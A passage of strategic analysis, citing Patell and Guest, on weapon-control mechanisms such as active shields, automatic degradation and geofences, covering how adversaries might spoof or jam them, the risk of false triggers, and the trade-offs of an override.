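A lock that keeps a weapon from firing is another way to stop the weapon, so an enemy would have good reason to attack the lock. To keep an active shield locked, the enemy has to hide his attack from its sensors, which Patell and Guest think may often mean jamming them. To set off automatic degradation, he has to fake evidence that the owner struck first. That may be harder if the evidence is a coded message, but they suspect it might be easier to make radar or seismic sensors detect a false attack than to keep them from detecting a real one. They also expect each side to negotiate for conditions that it secretly knows how to fake.

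If the island's drones were active shields, the neighbour might not need an exploit, because its landing ships could cross the strait without firing and the drones might stay locked until troops were ashore. The designers could count an approaching fleet as an attack, but the drones might open fire on a naval exercise.

Automatic degradation would be dangerous even without an enemy. A trigger with a one in 10,000 chance of misfiring each day would have about a 31% chance of locking the owner's assets at least once in ten years. An override would help, but a state that really had struck first could use it to escape the punishment. Patell and Guest leave open whether to include an override. If it worked by radio, an enemy who had faked a first strike would also try to jam it.

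A geofence carries less risk of this kind than automatic degradation, where one convincing fake could lock everything connected to the trigger. An enemy could try to disable geofenced weapons with false satellite signals, but would have to broadcast them wherever the weapons were operating, and the owner would have a fair chance of noticing, as with jamming.
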